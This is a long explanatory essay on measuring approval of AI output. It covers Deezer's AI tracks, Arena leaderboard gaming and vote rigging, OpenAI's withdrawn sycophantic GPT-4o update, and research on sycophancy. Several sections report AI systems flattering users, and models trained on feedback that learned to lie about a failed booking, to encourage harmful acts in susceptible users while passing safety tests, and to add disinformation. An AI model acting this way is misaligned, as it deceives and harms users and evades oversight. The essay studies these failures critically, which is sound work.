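Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so few people come across them by accident. Their low share of streams therefore doesn't show that listeners heard AI music and rejected it. Comparing that share with AI music's share of uploads is also misleading, because the uploads are all new while the streams include decades of older music. A fairer test would compare plays of AI and human tracks that were uploaded in the same week and recommended equally often. Any AI track that Deezer's detection software misses counts as human. Deezer also licenses the software to other companies,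 which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

AI tracks get few plays, but probably not because they sound obviously artificial. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song. If the test required labeling all three correctly, guessing would have succeeded 12.5% of the time, so a success rate of 3% suggests that these particular songs misled people.

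*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one AI track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of people who stream music thought they had none. If everyone had 500 saved tracks and one in 600 tracks was by AI, about 57% of people would have at least one. The playlist figure is therefore compatible with AI music being a tiny part of what people play.

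Curiosity affects the counts too. In the survey, 61% of people who stream music said they would listen to a fully AI-generated track at least once to see what it was like. Counting only repeat plays would remove much of this effect, but not the effect of habit, because a song in a playlist keeps playing without anyone choosing it again.

### How the chatbot arena works

Votes are more deliberate than plays. The best-known source of votes on AI systems is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It is now a company that sells evaluations to the AI developers it ranks. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

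On Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The site reveals which models they were only after the visitor votes. Arena turns the votes into scores on the Elo scale.

Voters judge answers written to them. This helps when someone asks for a joke about their sister's wedding, because an outside rater wouldn't know the sister. But voters may favor an answer because it flatters them.

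Asking a bystander to vote on the same answers would show how much this matters. Arena's video rankings once allowed a similar comparison. Members of an online community could vote on videos that someone else had requested, and the site made a separate ranking from the requesters' votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, only the requester has been able to vote since the videos moved to its own website in 2026.

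People who visit Arena just to try out models may not need the answers to their questions. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models, and some of the users in these chats are in the middle of a task. Their votes began to count toward the rankings in May. The requests were longer and harder, but the votes had two biases. Users favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. The second bias could be habit, or a model may continue more smoothly from text written by a related model. Arena estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

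In June 2026, Arena added a ranking of AI agents that uses both votes and user behavior, such as whether people download the file an agent made or tell it to try again. Downloading a file is better evidence that it was useful than a vote from someone who was only curious. Behavior can still mislead. One score measured how often a model fixed a mistake right after the user complained. This gave models that made many mistakes many chances to do well and gave no credit to models that got everything right the first time. Arena corrected this in September.

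### Private tests and published scores

A developer can test several versions of a model on the arena without revealing its name, then release the one that scored best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million comparisons and found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. By May 2025, Arena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and about 400 of public ones.

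Publishing only the best of several scores rewards luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not really different. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish either score will publish the higher one.

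The two sides disagreed about how much a developer gains. From simulations, Singh and colleagues estimated the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

By a rough calculation, luck alone would raise the top score by an amount closer to Arena's figure. After 1,000 votes, the minimum before Arena lists a model, chance typically moves a score by about 11 points in either direction. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high on average. With 50 versions and 3,000 votes each, the excess would be about 14 points.

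The leading models are so close that even 22 points matter. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the top model won only 58% of votes against the 20th-place model, a gap of about 56 points. A version that gained 22 points by luck could therefore rise several places without being any better.

Voters also like some versions of a model more than others, and this part of the gain doesn't disappear as more votes come in. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model that had both looked good in their own tests, one scored 1097 and the other 1059. Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is good. This is a reasonable defense for jokes, since comedians also try out material in small clubs before they use it on television. But a ranking that compares the best of 27 attempts with someone else's only attempt has the same problem as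 a blind test that compares one writer's selected jokes with another's unselected ones.

Testing on the arena also gives developers data from its users. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data. To test the effect of such data, they trained a model on mixtures with different shares of it. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI model judges the answers to that benchmark's 500 questions, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have responded. The result is still a good reason to think that developers can improve their results on arena-style requests without improving much elsewhere.

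Part of the dispute was about which models count as open. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had put open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, when it was really 40.9%. The lower figure covered only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings Singh and colleagues' own total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Both sides also had something to gain. Singh and several of the other researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the arena. Arena depends on developers and the public trusting its rankings.

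### The Llama 4 that people voted for

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Willison quotes Meta's announcement that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the arena. That score put the model just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But users soon discovered that the version they could download was different from the one in the arena.

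The arena's operators said that Meta should have made clear it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model and added the downloadable version to the ranking. That version came 32nd, though many models had similar scores (The Decoder, 2025). Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

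People did prefer the customized model's answers, and there is no sign that anyone faked a vote. The score was misleading because the public couldn't get that model. The case also shows that a developer can move a model a long way up the ranking by tuning it for votes. Finding out whether the customized version was worse at anything would require testing both versions on tasks with known answers.

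### How easily could someone rig the votes?

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether a dishonest developer could manipulate the ranking, always using simulations or copies of old votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that, if the site had no defenses, moving a leading model a few places would take roughly a thousand votes, and larger moves would take a few thousand. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) put the number of votes needed in the hundreds.

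*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100,000 public votes on 55 models to study three kinds of manipulation: dishonest voting, choosing requests that suit one model, and entering extra models. Each could raise a model by as many as 15 to 20 places, and together they could raise it by up to 45. Gains of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes.

Entering extra models works because a competitor's rank can depend on who else takes part, as it did for the daring and mild jokes.

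Rankings can shift in the same way when nobody is cheating. If most visitors one month ask for puns, a model that is good at puns will rise, even if it is bad at every other kind of joke. Publishing separate scores for different kinds of request reduces this problem.

These studies show what manipulation could do, but they don't show that anyone has done it. In early 2025, the arena's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. They already limited how fast people could vote and blocked automated programs, and they were adding logins and further checks. Since September 2025, they have also removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. Anyone ranking jokes would have to use such a filter carefully, because tastes in jokes vary so much that a sincere voter with an unusual sense of humor could look like someone voting at random.

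### The arena's rules in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out its current policy. The table compares that policy with the five changes Singh and colleagues recommended.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Developers receive private results and can withdraw a model |
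| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several, if the system has room |
| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Selective release is therefore still possible. Arena's main remedy is to mark a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Arena first planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten versions at once, and only until 2,000 new votes came in. The current rule covers any model tested anonymously but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

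New votes only partly correct an inflated score if Arena pools them with the old ones. If a model's first 1,000 votes inflated its score by 22 points and Arena pooled them with 2,000 new votes, the score would still be about 7 points too high. Using only the new votes would remove the error.

The policy deals more directly with what Meta did. A developer that wants a score before the full release must confirm in writing that the public will get the tested model, and must release it within two weeks. If the two models differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. A developer can still tune a model to win votes, but must then give users that same model.

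The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. A later version no longer mentions this. An instruction to be warm and funny could win votes without any change to the model, so it would help if the ranking listed each model's instructions.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

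In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two posts OpenAI wrote to explain what had happened, the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

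Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on its standard sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and others the old one. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and how people used the chatbot. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, though none named sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' vague unease, and it released the update.

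The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the model had been trained partly to earn thumbs-ups, which the test then counted. If users reward flattery, both the training and the test will favor it, and adding more users will only make the wrong answer more precise. Llama had a similar role in HumorGen, where it chose the training jokes and then judged the results, although the researchers also used a second judge.

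OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up can show that someone enjoyed hearing that their business plan is brilliant, but not that they regretted it after spending their savings.

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the signal would show how much it contributed.

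After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let some volunteers try new versions early. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to stop a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. This gives its expert testers more influence. They were right this time, but to learn how often their concerns are justified, OpenAI would need to record those concerns before each release and check them against what happened afterward.

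### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies have been ranking content by engagement for much longer. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking in early 2023. They compared the tweets it chose for about 800 American users with the tweets those users would have seen in chronological order, and asked the users about tweets from both feeds, including whether they wanted to see them.

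Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the ranking, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But they did not prefer the political tweets it chose, 62% of which expressed anger, compared with 52% of the political tweets in the time-ordered feed. The ranking also promoted more hostility toward the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side.

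A reply can mean that someone enjoyed a post or that it annoyed them. A joke could get a hundred replies because people found it funny or because they were explaining why it wasn't funny, and a system that only counts replies will treat both as success.

What people say they want is also an imperfect standard. Some may say they want less anger because it sounds reasonable, then seek it out anyway. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by users' stated preferences, users saw less anger and hostility but also risked seeing less from the other political side. Whether that is an improvement depends on more than user satisfaction.

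### Chatbots chosen for longer conversations

A chatbot can increase engagement more directly than a ranking can, because it writes the next message itself. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues tried to increase engagement on Chai, an app where people chat with AI characters for entertainment. They used data on user behavior, such as whether people kept talking, to train a reward model that predicted how engaging a reply would be. The chatbot wrote several replies to each message, and the reward model picked one to send.

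The researchers tested the system on groups of 10,000 new users. It increased average conversation length by up to 70% and the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a small and now very old model, so the result is weak evidence of how engaging current chatbots are. But it shows that developers can raise engagement considerably by choosing among a model's replies, without improving the model itself.

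People may well talk longer to a chatbot in an entertainment app because they are having more fun, and coming back the next day is better evidence of this than staying another minute. But a chatbot could also prolong a conversation by ending every message with a question, leaving a story unfinished, or making a lonely person feel guilty about leaving, so conversation length can't show whether the writing is better. A good joke could even shorten the conversation, if the user leaves to tell a friend.

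## Experiments that train or select models for approval

Choosing a chatbot's replies by how well users respond to them, as Chai did, can favor flattery as well as quality. Several experiments have measured what else changes when a model gets better at winning people's approval.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose users' score for a joke is the sum of its quality and how much it flatters them. Quality and flattery vary independently across jokes, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The total score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The highest of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations, or 3.18 points, above the mean. Quality and flattery vary equally, so each accounts for half of that lead, and the winning joke is on average about 1.6 points better and 1.6 points more flattering than usual.

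If flattery instead has a standard deviation of f points, the average gains are:

quality gain = 2.25 / √(1 + f²)

flattery gain = 2.25 × f² / √(1 + f²)

| Standard deviation of flattery (f) | Quality gain, in points | Flattery gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 6.40 |

When flattery varies twice as much as quality, it makes up four-fifths of the winner's lead. The average amount of flattery doesn't matter, because if a chatbot put the same compliment in every joke, f would be 0 and the best joke would win.

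Quality rises in every row of the table, so selection still helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that with this kind of independent, bell-shaped error, true quality must rise with the score. In its experiments, the reward that stood in for true quality sometimes fell as the score rose, so real scores must break at least one of the assumptions.

Selecting from more jokes can produce a worse winner when flattery is rare but powerful. Suppose 2% of jokes contain a compliment so welcome that they beat every joke without it. Picking the best of 10 jokes raises quality by 1.27 points on average, because usually none of the ten has the compliment. The average gain falls to 0.99 points for the best of 50 and 0.80 for the best of 100, because the winner is increasingly likely to be an ordinary joke with the compliment attached.

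*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in general terms. If the error in a score follows a bell curve, high scores remain a fairly good sign of quality, but high scores can stop being one if extreme errors are more common. For the first case, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that harder selection keeps raising quality when extreme errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit.

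A model can become more flattering even if users dislike flattery on average. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), picking the best of several outputs makes an unwanted trait more common when it is overrepresented among the very highest-scoring outputs. For example, selection would still favor compliments if nine out of ten annoyed people but the tenth delighted them.

### Winning customers, voters and likes

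In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each character chose between two messages about the same subject.

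The models trained on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, which did better on average, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for faults. The table gives the results for the second version.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Fault | Before training | After training |
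|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Deceptive selling | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Deceptive selling | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look neater than it is by pairing results from different trained models. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from one training method, and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from the other. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, 7.5% more engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, describe the same trained model.

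The faults were also rare, which the relative increases don't show. Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive selling was an increase from about 23 pitches to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rise in disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to explain that way. But Llama's disinformation fell on the same task while its win rate rose, so more approval didn't always come with more disinformation.

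"Disinformation" here means any number that wasn't in the source. For example, a trained model's post put the death toll from a bombing at 80, when the source article gave it as at least 78. That is a fault in a news post, but the same check would also flag comic exaggeration, such as a comedian's claim to have waited 900 years for a bus.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. On average, deceptive selling rose by 18% and election disinformation didn't change. Encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The gain in approval therefore seems more robust than the increase in harmful behavior.

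To test the results on real people, El and Zou showed 38 online workers pairs of pitches for 49 products. The workers chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulation. This is good evidence that simulated customers can predict which pitches people like, but it doesn't show that people liked the deceptive ones. The workers didn't see the original product descriptions, so they couldn't have noticed that a trained model had invented a silicone watch case. A customer who received the product might notice, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish fabrication. They didn't test speeches or social media posts on people.

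### Learning which users to manipulate

A model that interacts with individual users can learn to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the failure. They tended to react badly when told of an error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

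In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. At first, every user rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to give it. When the researchers made only 2% of users reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified them from background details, such as signs that a user was gullible or too dependent on the therapist. It still targeted them when the details didn't mention gullibility.

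An average approval rating can't reveal this, because approval is highest when both groups get what they reward. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on those tests as it had before training.

Two remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

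All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers had programmed them to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The main model was small and is now old, although Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior.

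A chatbot trained on laughter would have a legitimate reason to treat users differently, since some like puns and others hate them. But if one user rewards puns and another rewards compliments, the same training will teach the model to supply both.

### Do people's choices teach models to flatter?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether the human choices that developers use for training cause sycophancy. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers by 23 features and fitted a formula to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

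Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 messages in which a user stated a misconception. Crowd workers usually preferred an answer that corrected the user and explained why over one that agreed persuasively, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the answer that agreed with the user higher 45% of the time.

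This test measures persuasion more than flattery. The workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the false answers didn't necessarily match their beliefs. The researchers had also selected each false answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, which made it unusually convincing.

Optimizing for the reward model had mixed effects. In one test, a user asked about a famous poem but named the wrong poet. Chatbots repeated the mistake less often when the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, but more often as reinforcement learning went on.

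Later work makes it less likely that a general human preference for agreement is the main cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers validated the user in three collections of human choices. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena's and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for validation was often strongest when the user was right, in which case agreeing is good advice.

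Chatbot Arena has a worrying exception. When users made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, the difference was 23.4 points in favor of validation, whereas in Community Alignment it was 2.3 points against. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that arena voters may pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment may encourage people to think about values.

Flattery may also begin before a model learns from preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. After training on example answers but before preference training, every model scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The study tested no model larger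 than 8 billion parameters, and it doesn't show what happens when a company trains on its own users' thumbs-up clicks, as OpenAI did before it withdrew its GPT-4o update.

Giving a model information about the user can also increase agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. This is a problem for humor, because a profile that helps a chatbot choose a joke for its audience may also make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't.

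### Advice people like and what it does to them

People can approve of an answer that serves them badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 American participants. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticized that person's actions. In the third, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

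Participants who talked with the affirming chatbot about their own conflict rated its answers 9% higher for quality than the other group did. They also trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. But they felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, that willingness was 28% and 21% lower. Telling participants that the advice came from a person instead of an AI didn't change its effect on their judgment, although they rated the supposedly human advice higher.

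The experiments had no neutral condition, so participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking flattery. A neutral condition would be hard to create, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined disputes provide better evidence of harm, because outsiders had already judged them.

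### Pleasing an audience and pandering to it

Researchers could detect harm in these experiments because they could compare the answers with something else, such as a product description or the verdict of outsiders. A joke that makes its audience laugh usually doesn't contradict anything of this kind. If a user asks for a joke and enjoys it, the chatbot has done what the user wanted. Even a compliment can be part of what the user asked for, as in a wedding toast.

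Flattery can mislead users, however, when they ask whether their own joke is funny. A user who plans to tell the joke at a wedding is asking how the guests will react, and "This will get a huge laugh" is a prediction that can be wrong.

Pandering is harder to identify. A comedian can get applause by insulting a politician everyone in the room dislikes, and the audience may sincerely enjoy it. But if a plain statement of the same opinion would please them just as much, they are applauding the opinion more than the joke.

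The speeches in El and Zou's study offer the closest measurement of pandering. GPT-4o checked them for charged populist phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which can win support without making a factual claim. With the second training method, the share of speeches with such phrases rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The share also rose in all four combinations of model and training method when the audience had only demographic descriptions. The increases are modest but were more consistent than the increases in disinformation. A model trained for audience approval could learn to pander in its jokes too, though none of these experiments tested that.

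### Feedback on users' own writing

Sharma and colleagues tested five chatbots for flattery about poems without having to decide how good the poems were. They asked for comments on the same AI-written poems, arguments and math solutions, sometimes adding that the user had written the text, liked it or disliked it. The comments were generally warmer when the user said they had written or liked the text, and harsher when the user said they disliked it. Because the text was the same, its quality couldn't explain the difference.

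Some of that difference may be tact. A good teacher is also gentler with a bad poem's author than with a stranger who asks about it. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers struggle to distinguish sycophancy from personalization, and that none of the studies they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive sycophancy. Tact doesn't explain the harsher comments well, though, because someone who dislikes a poem doesn't need to hear that it is worse than it is.

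In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure excessive praise by adding up the praise in a reply and subtracting the amount the user's contribution deserves. A contribution deserves more praise the more it exceeds what one would expect from that user, so a five-year-old deserves more than an engineer for solving the same easy sum. By this measure, 12.0% of replies by Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.4 and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

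Excessive praise was far more common when the task had no single right answer. Claude's rate was 0.3% for chemistry questions and 41.9% for moral reasoning. The method may exaggerate this contrast, because it adds up praise sentence by sentence and replies about moral questions are probably longer. What counts as excessive is also partly a matter of opinion. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed with each other at 0.58 and with the researchers at 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

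Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave models sentences that sound deep but mean almost nothing. When a user described as a teacher offered "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude praised its "poetic, contemplative quality". Someone could sincerely enjoy the sentence, so this example is closer to a question of taste than the chemistry problems are. The researchers didn't test jokes or stories, which would have required estimating how good each one was.

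People's choices may encourage some of this praise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked separately at unverifiable claims about users' own actions and work. People preferred the more validating answer by about 8 percentage points in Anthropic's collection and Chatbot Arena, but preferred the less validating one by 1.5 points in Community Alignment. The category is broader than creative writing, so these figures are only a rough guide to how people react to comments on their poems.

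A chatbot can also fail a writer by praising a story when it should point out a problem. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) introduced flaws into 1,300 stories and asked models for feedback. The feedback was specific and mostly accurate, but the models often missed the biggest flaw and misjudged when to criticize or praise. Planting the flaws gives the test something like an answer key, but the test can't show whether a model would recognize a story that has no mistakes but is dull.

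Training can reward useful criticism instead of the writer's immediate approval. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained with reward models that had learned from annotators' judgments of feedback. In a manual evaluation, only 2.8% of its feedback received the lowest of five quality scores, and 4.7% the second lowest. But the model follows the annotators' consensus, which the paper acknowledges may not match a particular author's style or culture. It might therefore advise a writer who broke a convention on purpose to follow it.

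## Ways to measure liking without rewarding flattery

Testers have to ask people whether they like a model's jokes, but people also like compliments, so a model can earn high ratings by flattering them. Testers can change who votes, how they count the votes, when they ask, or what else they measure. Each change keeps some kinds of flattery from raising the ratings, but most also lose some information about the joke.

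### Asking people the joke wasn't written for

Letting bystanders vote on a chatbot's jokes removes most of the reward for personal flattery. If the chatbot tells a user that only someone so sharp will get the next joke, the compliment isn't directed at the bystander who rates it. However, a bystander may lack the context for some jokes, such as one about the user's sister.

When picking the best of 50 jokes, a bystander is a better judge than the user if missing context causes less error in the bystander's ratings than flattery causes in the user's. If the user picks, quality improves by 2.25 / √(1 + f²) points, where f measures how much flattery varies compared with quality. If a bystander picks, g replaces f and measures the error from missing context. If f is 1 and g is 0.5, the gain is 1.59 points when the user picks and 2.01 when the bystander does. If g is 2, the bystander's gain is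 only 1.01 points. Adding bystanders won't help if they all miss the same reference. Showing them the user's whole request would help, but the user would have to agree to it.

No study seems to have measured f or g for jokes. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers usually preferred a correction to a reply that agreed with someone else's misconception, so bystanders can resist some flattery. The experiment had no flattered users to compare them with.

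Using bystanders as raters doesn't prevent pandering, since those who share the user's politics will enjoy the same insults. A tester could check for pandering by also asking the bystanders to rate a plain statement of the opinion behind the joke, but this is only a proposal.

### Adjusting the votes for length and formatting

Voters may favor an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. In 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to remove this advantage from the rankings. Its method, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model. If b is the natural logarithm of a competitor's strength, the ordinary model is:

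ln(odds that A beats B) = b_A − b_B

The adjusted model is:

ln(odds that A beats B) = b_A − b_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings. Each c measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The program estimates the c values and the strengths together from the votes.

To calculate z for length, the program first divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum. An answer twice as long as its rival gets 1/3, while a 520-word answer compared with a 500-word one gets about 1/50. The program then rescales these numbers so that a difference of one standard deviation counts as 1.

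Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and lists, headings and bold text had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. With two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would have odds of e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, and would win 56% of the votes. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025.

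The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. Suppose writer A beats writer B in 60% of votes, and A's jokes are always one standard deviation longer. The logarithm of A's odds is 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, or a win rate of 54%. That correction is right if voters were simply impressed by longer jokes, but it takes away credit A earned if the extra words built up a situation that made the punchline work. We can't tell from the votes alone which happened, and LMSYS acknowledges that length may go along with better content.

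In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. Adjusting for formatting, length and language, including how varied the vocabulary was, moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places in the ranking. On Compar:IA's public ranking in July 2026, switching on the site's own style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

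The researchers then compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes, such as tests of science and programming. A ranking adjusted only for formatting agreed slightly less with each of the seven than the unadjusted ranking, although chance could explain each difference. The adjustment clearly changes what the ranking measures, but these results don't show that it makes the ranking a better measure of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. They also propose an experiment that would settle the question by showing voters identical content with randomly assigned formatting.

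Jokes have no outside benchmark. A tester can prevent formatting from affecting judgments by showing every joke in plain text, and can reduce the effect of length by giving all writers the same word limit. Any adjustment for the remaining differences in length should appear beside the raw result.

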